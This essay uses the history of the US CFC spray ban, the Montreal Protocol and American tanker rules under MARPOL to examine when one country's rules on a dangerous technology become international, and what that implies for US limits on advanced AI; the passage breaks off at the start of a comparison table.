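# When one country's rules on a dangerous technology become international rules, and what that implies for American AI law

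## How a national rule becomes an international one

Governments usually regulate a dangerous technology at home before they agree on anything abroad. The state that adopts a rule before any international agreement requires it is the first mover. Its own companies bear the cost of the limit while foreign ones carry on as before, and if the danger crosses borders, its citizens remain exposed. Many national limits stay national or are abandoned, as these disadvantages would suggest, but some have grown into international regimes. A regime is a set of rules that several states accept by treaty, informal agreement or matching national laws, usually with some body or procedure to maintain it. American restrictions on the gases that thin the ozone layer grew into a regime in the 1980s. The European ban on hormone-treated beef did not, and the United States kept its own rules even though the ban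 cost it an important export market.

Whether national rules become international now matters for American law on advanced AI, because a limit that binds only American developers does not restrict developers in other countries, most importantly China. Most of the evidence on how rules spread comes from older technologies, and most of the theory comes from political scientists who studied trade, banking and pollution.

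Much of that theory began as a reply to the prediction of a "race to the bottom", in which governments loosen their rules one after another to keep companies from leaving. The model was Delaware, which drew company registrations from the rest of the United States by writing the rules that managers liked best. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, reviewed the research and found little sign of such a race between countries. One reason is that complying with environmental law costs most firms too little to justify moving a factory. This finding may not hold for a strategic technology, where the losses from holding back could be far larger.

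### Spread through firms and spread through law

A national rule spreads through firms when foreign companies follow it to sell in the country that made it, though their own law does not require it. It spreads through law when other governments write a similar rule into their own law or into a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls these the de facto and the de jure Brussels effect, after the city where the European Union makes its rules. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) describes a sequence in which firms move first. Exporters adapt to the strict rule, then lobby their own government to impose it on everybody, because competitors who sell only at home have not had to adapt. Often the lobbying never happens or fails. Bradford's examples are competition, privacy and food safety, where much of the world's business follows European rules while American law stays the same.

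For a dangerous technology, it matters a great deal whether a national rule spreads through trade or through law. A company that follows a foreign rule to make sales can drop it if the sales end. An army, a state laboratory or a firm that serves only its home market has no commercial reason to follow it at all. Law can constrain them, but only if their own government intends to enforce it.

### The routes

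The route scholars have studied most is conditional market access, in which a country bars the sale of goods that break its rule. Each foreign producer then weighs the cost of adapting against the sales it would lose. If it adapts, it can either run a separate production line for laxer countries or sell the compliant version everywhere. Bradford gives the example of a European directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. Japanese and Korean carmakers, which had a strong presence in Europe, adjusted to the directive, but it hardly affected American carmakers, which sold virtually no cars there.

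Supplier leverage is the power of a state that controls an input others cannot easily get elsewhere. Congress used it in 1978, when it made most nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons conditional on international inspection of all their civil nuclear plants. The leverage lasts only while the input is scarce, and using it tends to end the scarcity sooner. Simmons (2001) points out in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, a study of financial regulation, that refusing to supply a country raises the returns to anyone willing to supply it.

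Companies that already have to follow a rule often want their rivals to follow it too. American tuna boats, which had to meet a dolphin-protection standard, backed an import ban on tuna from Mexican boats that did not meet it. The same pressure can arise in a country that adopts the rule later. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) describes how German carmakers in the 1980s were already building cleaner cars for the American market, which strengthened their government's push for stricter emission limits across the European Community. The new limits put some of the carmakers' European rivals at a disadvantage.

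Governments also copy a foreign rule because it seems to solve a problem they have. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes learning, in which a government waits to see whether the rule works before copying it, from imitation, in which it does not wait. China has often copied European law. Ma Xiuhong, a former vice minister of commerce, acknowledged that China's competition law borrowed from Europe's. But China copies selectively. Its 2021 data protection law protects citizens from companies much as European law does, but does not restrain the state.

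Finally, a state can threaten the holdouts or reward them for adopting its rules. The threat is often a trade clause, which restricts trade with states that are outside an agreement or lack comparable rules. As a reward, the European Union has offered its neighbours membership in return for adopting its environmental law. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic adopted it on paper before they joined. In her chapter on these countries in Vogel and Kagan's volume, Diahanna Post found an enormous gap between official policy and actual practice. The editors call this "Potemkin harmonization".

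### When markets carry the rule

David Vogel called the spread of strict rules from one jurisdiction to others "trading up." He also called it the "California effect," because manufacturers who had adapted to California's strict rules found it cheaper to build everything that way. Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make it likely: the rule governs a product rather than how it is made; the strict country's market is large next to the follower's; adapting costs little compared with what access to that market is worth; and the follower sells mainly to countries with significantly stricter rules than its own.

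The condition about products is the difficult one here, because much of what governments fear in a technology lies in the process, such as how a laboratory handles a virus or how a company trains an AI model. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf observed that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one, so a buyer's product standards give the steelmaker no reason to clean up. Still, the tuna ban shows that a state can sometimes regulate process through trade. The ban shut out fish because of how boats had caught it, lasted more than a decade despite successful challenges under world trade rules, and ended with stricter Mexican standards and an international treaty on dolphins.

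For years the evidence for trading up consisted largely of such stories, and statistical studies that lumped all trade together had mixed results. Perkins and Neumayer tested the idea more precisely on developing countries' car emission standards, counting only trade in cars and parts and looking at where the exports went. Countries that exported more to places with strict standards tended to have stricter standards themselves, as did countries with more foreign investment in their car industries. These are correlations, and Perkins and Neumayer chose the car industry partly because they expected the effect to be strong there.

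Bradford explains why a large market is not enough to spread a country's rules abroad. The state also needs regulators who can enforce the rule and shut violators out of the market, and the political will to be stricter than others. It has to regulate something that can't move to another jurisdiction, such as consumers, rather than something that can, such as capital or ship registrations. And companies must find it impractical to make different versions of a product for different markets, a condition she calls non-divisibility. When all these conditions hold, she argues, the strictest regulator prevails even if other large powers disagree.

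Non-divisibility is a doubtful assumption for anything online. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) loaded 525 globally popular websites in each of ten countries. On 28% of the sites, cookie banners appeared in all ten, which is some sign that European rules are spreading. But the same sites made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers on average when the visitor came from an EU country. Operators can see roughly where a visitor is and adjust, so European law mainly protects Europeans, an effect the researchers call a "Brussels shield". For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung expect the outcome to depend on how early in development a rule applies. A developer can easily remove a label from a chatbot's interface for other markets. Confining a change in how it trains the underlying model to one market is much harder, because the developer would have to maintain two lines of development.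 *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found only slight signs of the EU's AI Act in chatbot makers' privacy documents so far.

### When markets pull the other way

Bradford and Vogel mostly describe cases where a foreign firm gains by complying, while Simmons asks what happens when it does not gain. She studied finance in the 1980s and 1990s, when the United States and Britain so dominated the business that they could regulate first and leave others to react. She argues that the result depends on whether other governments gain by copying the rule, and on whether their failure to copy it hurts the country that regulated first. The table shows what she expects in each combination, with her examples.

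| | Failure to copy hurts the first mover | Failure to copy does it little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Others gain by copying | Bank capital rules: markets do most of the work, and an international body informs and advises | Accounting standards for share offerings: countries copy one by one, with little need for a body |
| Others gain by holding out | Money laundering: the first mover applies political pressure, usually through a body that monitors and punishes | Information sharing between securities regulators: national rules stay different |

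Bank capital rules set how much of its own money a bank must hold against losses. After the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed on a common approach. The central bankers of the G-10, a group of rich countries, adopted guidelines based on it in December 1987. Many developing countries then adopted the 8 percent minimum, though nothing obliged them to, because a bank from a country with lax rules looked like a risky partner. Money laundering creates the opposite incentive, because each financial centre that cracks down on it sends more business to those that have not. A government that profits from cheating also has reason to lie about it. Simmons therefore predicts an institution that gathers its own information. Such an institution would help with verification, the means by which one state can check that another is keeping a rule.

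Limits on dangerous technologies seem to belong in the same row of the table as money laundering, because if one country gives up a weapon or a very capable AI system, a rival that keeps it gains an edge. But a government that comes to see the technology as a hazard to itself has its own reasons to copy the limit, which moves the case up the table towards bank capital. Much of the disagreement over whether China would ever match an American limit on AI is about which row that limit belongs in.

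Simmons also assumes a first mover strong enough to make others comply. Vogel and Kagan offer ocean fishing as a counterexample. Governments have signed treaty after treaty, many at American urging, and fish stocks have kept falling. The treaties are hard to enforce because nobody can watch thousands of boats, owners re-register them in countries with laxer rules, and fish barred from one market will sell in another.

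In a 2007 summary of his book *All Politics Is Global* for Cato Unbound, the political scientist Daniel Drezner calls a concert of great powers "a necessary and sufficient condition for effective global governance". By great powers he means governments with very large markets, which at the time he took to be the United States and the European Union. They agree when changing their existing rules is easy. Changing the rules on genetically modified crops would have been hard for both, because farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups would not give way, and the rest of the world split between two sets of rules. Bradford denies that such a standoff can last where her conditions hold, because companies will adopt the stricter rule without an agreement. The two positions are closer than they look, because rival standards survive where sellers can serve the two blocs separately, which is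 where her condition of non-divisibility fails.

Ann Florini, replying to Drezner in Cato Unbound (2007), observed that his explanation depends on a single factor, the cost of adjustment. The explanation becomes circular if a high cost is inferred from a refusal. Drezner does offer a way to estimate the cost beforehand, as he expects it to be highest in mature industries and in those that cannot move. His list of great powers is more dated, because any great-power concert on AI would have to include China. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, thinks countries with similar interests are more likely to form clubs, with strong pressures towards isolation even then.

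### Who does the pushing

A government with a domestic rule may never try to export it. Elizabeth DeSombre argues that some do because of a coalition of environmentalists and industry, or "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and illegal liquor sellers who both had reason to favour a ban on Sunday sales. Regulation puts a domestic industry at a disadvantage, so the industry wants its foreign competitors to bear the same burden, and environmentalists supply the public reason. In *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*, DeSombre (1995) examined 13 American laws that threatened import restrictions over conservation and traced them to this mixture of interests. In her later book, she found no case in which one group started an attempt without engaging the interests of the other. She also found that whether the target country gave in depended largely on American market power.

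In a review of *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000), Stevis objected that the book treats the state almost only as a recipient of pressure, although state agencies have taken the lead on subjects such as nuclear power. The objection is strong for any technology with military uses, because a defence ministry that wants other countries to accept a limit may not need an industry's support.

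### Three claims to test

Market size, verification and timing run through all of these theories, and each makes a claim that history could contradict.

According to the market-size claim, a rule spreads further the more foreign producers of the regulated good depend on the market of the country that regulates first. National income is a poor measure of that dependence, as the American carmakers show. A rule that spread from a country with little buying power would count against the claim, as would one that did not spread even though foreign sellers badly needed the market. The beef hormone ban already counts against a version that considers dependence alone. Sebastiaan Princen, who studied that dispute, found that the cost to the United States of changing its rules was substantial, so the claim has to weigh dependence against that cost.

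The claim about verification is that states accept and keep a limit on a dangerous technology when they can check on one another. But states can accept a limit without keeping it. They signed the fishing treaties without effective policing, which suggests that verification matters less for joining than for complying afterwards. A limit that states observed for decades with no means of checking would be strong evidence against the claim, while an easily checked limit that nobody joined would show only that verification is not enough.

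Timing is the hardest of the three to define. The claim is that a rule spreads more easily if the first mover acts before other governments have their own rules and before industries have invested in different practices. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that the first rule on a subject is more likely to be the one others copy, and that China's early AI regulations left less room for European influence there. Early rules that everyone ignored would count against the claim, as would late rules that displaced established national laws. "Early" needs to be defined before anyone looks at the outcome, because otherwise any rule that spread could be described as well timed.

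### Whether the first mover caused the spread

Two countries may have similar laws simply because they had the same problem. In 2018 California passed a law requiring bots to disclose that they are bots, and in January 2022 China proposed that people should be told when content was AI-generated. Siegmann and Anderljung thought California's law might have inspired China's proposal, but they looked for evidence and found none.

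The order of events is the easiest thing to establish, though a draft can have influence before it becomes law. People outside Europe were discussing the AI Act while it was still a proposal. But adopting a similar rule later proves little by itself, so the recorded reasons for adopting it matter too. Reformers in California, Massachusetts and Maine cited the EU's chemicals law in their own proposals. Such citations are useful but weak evidence, because politicians like to cite a respectable foreign model for something they wanted anyway. Evidence that a government acted under a specific pressure is stronger. By some accounts, Japan, Germany and France accepted the Anglo-American bank capital rules because they feared that their banks would otherwise fall short of the standards in London and New York.

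Other causes also need ruling out. A disaster can prompt many governments to act at once without any of them leading. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups and large oil companies both had a stake in preventing another spill, and stricter tanker rules followed. New science can have the same effect when researchers in many countries read the same findings and advise their governments accordingly.

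Judging the first mover's influence also requires estimating what would have happened without it. Researchers can sometimes compare those who were exposed to its rule with those who were not, as Perkins and Neumayer did with car exporters. Where no such comparison exists, the best guide is how far other governments had already got on their own. If they were already drafting the same ban, the first mover may deserve credit only for bringing it forward by a few years or making it stricter.

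## The American ban on CFC sprays and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1978 the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as propellants in spray cans. CFCs are synthetic gases that neither burn nor poison people, and manufacturers also used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina had proposed that the gases rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed this ozone loss at the time of the ban. In 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs, and every country has since joined the treaty. Few other countries adopted the spray ban, so its part in producing the treaty is not obvious.

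### A ban with few imitators

The ban was narrow. Spray makers could still use CFCs as solvents and active ingredients, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The ban did not cover refrigerators or foam. Compliance was also fairly easy because, as Falkner notes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, aerosol companies faced low technical barriers to switching away from CFCs.

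A few other countries acted at about the same time. In her *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, Barbara Blum (1980), the EPA's deputy administrator, told governments in Oslo that Sweden and Norway had banned CFC propellants and that a Canadian ban would take effect that May. She had good reason to advertise American influence, but she did not claim that any of the three had copied the United States, and all of them could read the same research.

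The European Community adopted a milder rule. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) required the nine member states to stop their industries from adding capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types, and to cut the use of these gases in spray cans by at least 30 percent from 1976 levels by the end of 1981. A limit on capacity restrains output only when factories are already running close to full. World output in 1980 was 21 percent below its 1974 peak, based on figures in the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981), so European producers could probably have raised output without adding capacity.

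Any lasting solution had to include Europe. Blum put American production at about 551 million pounds a year, a little under 30 percent of the 1977 world total of about 1,927 million. Of the nineteen company groups that reported to the Chemical Manufacturers Association for 1980, eight had their headquarters in the Community and five in the United States. Sprays still accounted for 38 percent of these companies' sales of the two gases that year, and most of those sales must have been outside the United States, because the American market was closed to CFC propellants. Sales for refrigeration and for rigid foam rose by 42 percent between 1974 and 1980, and this growth would in time have offset the reductions from the spray bans.

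Blum announced in Oslo that the United States would propose capping its total production at the 1979 level. She also conceded that no country could solve the problem alone, however strict its rules. The cap never took effect, and the EPA's chronology lists no further American limit until 1988.

This first round produced no treaty, for several reasons. The science was still a hypothesis, and falling production made the problem look less urgent. The chemical industry in Europe and America disputed the evidence and fought regulation at every level. The American ban also did not spread through firms, because it failed Bradford's condition of non-divisibility. A factory could fill one can with CFCs for Hamburg and another with a different gas for Chicago. In Simmons's scheme, ozone belonged in the same category as money laundering, because a country that kept using CFCs saved money while the damage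 reached everyone, including the countries that had stopped.

In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, but it committed them only to cooperate on research and to take unspecified "appropriate" measures. The convention was useful in practice because it allowed members to add protocols with real limits later.

### What changed by 1987

In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to follow up on its 1980 proposal. The settlement committed the agency to decide by 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. American producers now had reason to expect a second, broader set of domestic rules that would not apply to their foreign competitors.

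DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that this fear played a large part. She argues that stricter American rules seemed inevitable and that the companies preferred uniform international ones. Their lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, both came out for international regulation. Here again, companies wanted their rivals bound by the same rules, but any company developing a substitute could also expect a treaty to create foreign customers for it.

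DuPont changed its position in 1986, when it declared support for an international cap on the growth of CFC emissions. This was well short of the cuts that governments agreed a year later, but Falkner credits the company with single-handedly breaking the industry's united front. Many observers suspected a commercial plan, because DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s and revived the programme in 1986. But it had little to sell yet and was relying on further research. As late as 1988, the industry did not expect commercial quantities of HFC-134a, the leading replacement in refrigeration, before 1993. The British company ICI was also only months behind DuPont in developing it, so a treaty would not have given DuPont the market to itself.

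The other major event was the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, which scientists publicised in 1985. Accounts differ on how much it mattered. DeSombre stresses that negotiators were still dealing with a theoretical problem, because nobody had seen CFCs destroy the ozone layer. Falkner writes that by 1985 environmentalists, policymakers and even some industrialists already accepted the case for precaution. The hole made the danger easier to believe in. But French and American officials learned of it at the same time, and the French producer Atochem still opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, so the science alone cannot explain why the French and American positions differed.

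The prospect of American regulation best explains the 1987 agreement. It explains why American companies changed sides when many of their competitors did not, and why the American government could push for a treaty without fighting its own industry. It explains much less about why Europe agreed, and the ozone hole probably mattered more there. Substitutes were the third most important factor in the agreement because they were still mostly promises, although they became decisive afterwards. The lawsuit mattered mainly because it made the threat of regulation credible, and it is hard to say how long the EPA would have waited without it.

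The 1978 American ban contributed indirectly to the Montreal Protocol. DeSombre writes that it prompted the first work on substitutes and showed companies that more rules could follow. Norway and Sweden also had bans, but neither had a CFC producer like DuPont that could be won over to supporting international rules.

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, attributes the treaty's success partly to its benefits exceeding its costs for most countries. For some influential countries, acting alone would have been worthwhile. If so, the United States would have cut its own CFC use anyway, and what needs explaining is how it got everyone else to do the same.

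### The protocol and its trade clause

The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Industrial countries had to cut their use of the main CFCs to half the 1986 level by 1999 and freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used to put out fires. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year had ten more years to comply.

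The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A few small countries that supported it therefore could not bring it into force by themselves, and no country risked being bound by it while most of its competitors were not.

Each member had to report its production, imports and exports of the chemicals every year. Nobody had the right to inspect a factory, so governments accepted the limits with little more than each other's promises to keep them.

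Article 4, the trade clause, required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Amendments in 1990 also barred exports to non-members. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by supplying data showing that it met the protocol's limits. The governments also considered barring goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards, but later decided that this was not feasible, because these goods look the same as goods made without CFCs.

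The economist Scott Barrett treats the trade clause as central to the treaty's success. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008), he argues that an environmental treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require substantial cuts, all at once. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change did none of these. The United States stayed out, Canada joined and then missed its target by a wide margin, and the targets were small. Stricter targets would only have given more countries a reason to leave.

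A simple inequality, in the spirit of a model Barrett published in 1997, shows how a trade clause changes the decision to join. A state joins when

s · T > c − b

Here c is the state's cost of meeting the limits, and b is the benefit it gets from its own cuts. The benefit of other countries' cuts does not appear because the state gets it whether or not it joins, which is why it is tempted to stay out. T is the value of the trade that the clause covers, and s is the share of that trade the state does with members, so the state loses s · T by staying out.

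Suppose, purely for illustration, that c = 10, b = 2 and T = 20. Joining leaves the state 8 worse off. If members account for 30 percent of its trade, staying out leaves it only 6 worse off, so it stays out. If they account for half, staying out leaves it 10 worse off, so it joins. The two losses are equal at the tipping point, s = 8/20, or 0.4.

If all states resemble this one, then when there are few members, no state wants to join and the members want to leave. Past the tipping point, each new member raises s for the states still outside, until all have joined. Both outcomes are stable, so the difficulty is getting from the first to the second. The entry-into-force rule helped with this. If trade follows consumption, the rule's threshold of two thirds of world consumption is well above 0.4, so the restrictions would start only once they were strong enough to draw in the remaining states.

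The example is sensitive to the numbers:

| Change to the example | Net cost of joining (c − b) | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.4 |
| The clause covers less trade (T = 10) | 8 | 0.8 |
| The clause covers very little trade (T = 6) | 8 | None; the state never joins |
| A fund pays 4 of the cost | 4 | 0.2 |
| The state's own benefit is 12 | −2 | None needed; the state would act alone |

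Sunstein's influential states are in the last row. The clause did not affect whether they cut their own use, but it kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty. It mattered more for countries that could gain by staying out.

Some evidence suggests that it worked this way. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites Wagner (2015), who found that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify and attributed this to the trade restriction. This is the pattern a tipping model predicts. If countries had simply been free riding, each new member would have made it more comfortable for the rest to stay out.

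In their own paper, they are more cautious about trade clauses in general. A country that shuts out imports invites retaliation, and once their model includes this, linking trade to a common problem helps only if enough countries expect each other to take part. They tested this in two versions of a laboratory game. In one, a single player could force the whole group to link trade with contributions to a common good. In the other, linking required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Groups tried linkage more often when one player could impose it, but then failed to coordinate more often. On the whole, they ended up better off under the majority rule. These results favor a clause that many governments negotiate together, as they did in Montreal, over one that a first mover imposes alone.

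The trade threat in the Montreal clause was also unusually credible. CFCs and the products containing them were a small part of world trade, and a member that shut out foreign CFCs protected its own manufacturers while they paid to switch to substitutes. Barrett doubts that similar threats would be as credible for greenhouse gases, which are emitted in making nearly everything an economy produces.

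### Stricter limits and a fund

The protocol's original 50 percent cut would not have saved the ozone layer. In London in June 1990 the members agreed to end production of the main CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. They could do this quickly because the protocol lets two thirds of the members tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, which it calls an adjustment. Six months after formal notice, an adjustment binds every member, including those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

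Countries voted for stricter limits because companies had begun to invest in alternatives. DuPont spent over $30 million on them in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In *The Green Spiral*, Kelsey (2014) describes how regulation and industry investment reinforce each other. A weak first rule leads some companies to build plants for substitutes. Those companies then want a stricter rule to guarantee their market, and the stricter rule brings in more companies. As evidence, she compares countries. Britain, where industry invested early, supported strict limits sooner than France, where industry was slower to invest.

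Falkner agrees about the investment but gives governments less credit for directing it. Governments never seriously considered research programmes of their own, so they depended on the chemical companies to tell them how fast a phase-out could go. The companies' choices also shaped national positions. DuPont expanded production of HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, while ICI moved more decisively into HFCs, which do not damage it. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted an early end to HCFCs, while the United States was more reluctant. Their roles had been nearly the reverse a few years before.

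Developing countries had done little to damage the ozone layer, and protecting it ranked low among their concerns (a small b in the model). But their demand for refrigerators was about to grow enormously. At the London meeting, the members therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay for developing countries to switch to substitutes. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

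It is impossible to separate the effects of the fund and the trade clause on China's decision to join, because both encouraged it at the same time. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, describes the Chinese industry as export-oriented, which would have made exclusion expensive. But the clause had been in the protocol since 1987, and China joined only after the fund existed, so the fund was probably the deciding factor.

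The fund's executive committee, which has fourteen member states, did not approve grants automatically. At its third meeting, it rejected every work programme that the implementing agencies submitted, as confusing and overlapping. DeSombre still worried in 2000 that large developing countries might take the money and then refuse to complete their phase-outs. For CFCs, that fear proved largely wrong. China, the world's largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals and the fund's main beneficiary, phased out CFCs by the 2010 deadline, at least officially.

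### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

In May 2018 scientists from the American National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and European universities reported in *Nature* that since 2013 the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast as in the previous decade. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. This suggested new production, probably in East Asia.

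Air samples could not identify a factory, so the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, looked for one by buying chemicals online in China and testing them. It found CFC-11 in the mixtures that companies used to make insulating foam. According to the organisation, new building standards had increased demand for insulation just as China began to phase out the legal foaming agent, whose price rose, and small manufacturers secretly went back to CFC-11. The organisation estimated Chinese emissions at between 10,300 and 12,200 tonnes a year from 2012 to 2017. Scientists later traced more than half of the unexpected emissions to China.

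China's first response, at a meeting that July, was to denounce the campaigners' report as baseless and their methods as illegal, though it praised the *Nature* paper. Inspectors had followed up on all nineteen companies the campaigners named and had so far found no evidence at nine. Japan warned that it might be hard to keep paying into the fund at the same level if recipients were still producing the gas.

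Between August and October 2018, Chinese authorities inspected 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in products from ten of them and uncovered two production sites. In November, China acknowledged that its monitoring system for these chemicals was "extremely weak". In a second national campaign in 2019, inspectors carried portable detectors. The two sites accounted for only 29.9 tonnes, a tiny amount compared with the estimates, so the inspectors must have reached most producers too late or missed them. But emissions fell sharply, and Yang concludes that China acted in time to prevent a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

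Countries joined the Protocol, and mostly complied, without any factory inspections to verify that they did. When some producers cheated, official reports didn't show it. The emissions were detected by a network of air monitors that no government under suspicion controlled. This worked because CFCs escape into the atmosphere, which all countries share. Even so, about five years passed between the start of the emissions and the *Nature* paper.

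A similar gap has since opened between the amounts of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, that countries report and the amounts that instruments detect. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the members encouraged one another to share data voluntarily. The Ozone Secretariat reported that they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

### HFCs, and a first mover that falls behind

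The substitute HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate strongly, and by 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. That October, in Kigali, the members amended the protocol to cover them. Industrial countries must cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85 percent by the mid-2040s. Almost all members have met their first targets, and world production peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), 176 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment by 18 November 2026.

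This time, other countries acted before the United States. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) recounts that Nordic countries began restricting HFCs in the early 2000s and the European Union followed. In the United States, a court blocked federal limits in 2017, thirteen states wrote their own, and Congress did not pass a national law until 2020. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022. Under the second Trump administration, Congress has stopped paying into the Multilateral Fund, to which the United States historically contributed a quarter of the money, and the EPA has given companies five more years to phase out HFCs, as Chemnick reported in *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule* (2026).

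Eighteen states sued over the delay, according to Stempel (2026) in *US states, New York City sue EPA for relaxing climate rule*. Manufacturers sued too. Cheuk (2026) explained in *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback* that they had already spent money to comply and that the delay hurt them. This is an example of Kelsey's feedback in a country whose government has turned against the rule, and it is a good reason to expect the limits to survive in some form.

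The trade clause gives exporters another reason to want international rules. Its restrictions on HFC trade with non-members don't begin until 2033, but most countries have already ratified. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* argues that American withdrawal would do significant but not fatal damage, because alternatives to HFCs are now common in Europe and elsewhere and American producers still fear losing foreign markets.

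The protocol's weak point is its funding for developing countries. As negotiations began, allAfrica reported that an expert panel had estimated the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. The members settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new. That total is little more than half of the panel's lowest figure, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate.

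## American oil tanker rules and the MARPOL convention

Unlike a maker of spray cans, a tanker owner cannot easily keep a separate version for each country. The same ship, with the same hull, may unload in Texas one month and in Rotterdam the next. A large oil importer can therefore set rules for ships from anywhere by deciding which of them may dock, which is an unusually strong form of conditional market access. Shipowners can escape many national laws by registering a ship in Panama or Liberia, but the ship must still meet American rules to enter an American port.

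Tankers brought about 330 million tons of oil to the United States in 1990 and 391 million in 1994. *Operational Makeup of the Maritime Oil Transportation Industry*, a chapter of the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), counted 1,150 different tankers in this trade in 1990. The council estimated that there were about 3,000 single-hull tankers, which then made up most of the world's fleet, so roughly a third of all tankers served the United States. Each called at American ports fewer than three times that year on average, so many must have carried oil for other countries too.

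### The American threat and the 1978 conference

Governments had agreed on the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL, in 1973, but it had not yet taken effect. Much of it concerned oil that crews discharged on purpose. After unloading, a tanker's crew traditionally filled some of the cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out the others. The water mixed with a little oil left on the tank walls, and the crew pumped the mixture overboard before the next port. In *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1995) estimated that an average voyage discharged about 400 tons of oil. Together, tankers discharged a million tons or more a year, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

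A run of tanker accidents near the American coast in the winter of 1976–77 drew attention to accidental spills, and the Carter administration proposed its own rules. According to *Doing something about oil spills*, every tanker over 20,000 tons entering American coastal waters would need segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater, along with back-up radar, better emergency steering and a system that fills the cargo tanks with inert gas to prevent explosions. New tankers would also need a double bottom. The proposed rules covered foreign ships, which worried Americans who disliked their country acting alone.

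In February 1978, governments meeting in London under the United Nations shipping agency now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a protocol to MARPOL. It required large tankers built before 1980 to have either segregated ballast tanks or equipment for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, and those built after 1982 to have both. Most shipping states objected because segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and earned its owner nothing. According to Mitchell, they agreed largely to avoid the second hull that the United States was demanding, which would have cost even more.

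The United States dropped that demand. Later in 1978 Congress passed the Port and Tanker Safety Act, which required the same kinds of ballast and washing equipment. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (1981) explained to inspectors how the act related to the new international standards. The protocol, which had absorbed the 1973 convention, took effect in October 1983.

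Britain pressed for limits on oil discharges before the United States took the lead. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes Britain's commitment as mild and its influence over other countries as moderate. The United States had much stronger preferences and far more power, and it obtained stronger international rules. This only partly supports the claim about market size, because the Americans also had more than fifteen years of failed policies to learn from.

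### Double hulls

The *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in March 1989. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required the second hull that the United States had given up in negotiations in 1978. To carry oil in American waters, tankers ordered from 30 June 1990 onwards needed a double hull, which has an outer and an inner skin with a space between them. Starting in 1995, single-hull ships had to leave the trade on a schedule that depended on their size and age.

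Foreign ships carried much of America's imported oil, so the Coast Guard expected the law to have a large effect abroad. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995) recounts that the United States responded by proposing an international double-hull requirement to the IMO in November 1990, three months after the act passed. The members adopted one on 6 March 1992 by adding two regulations to MARPOL, Regulation 13F for new tankers and Regulation 13G for existing ones. They changed the American design in several ways.

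| | American law of 1990 | MARPOL amendments of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
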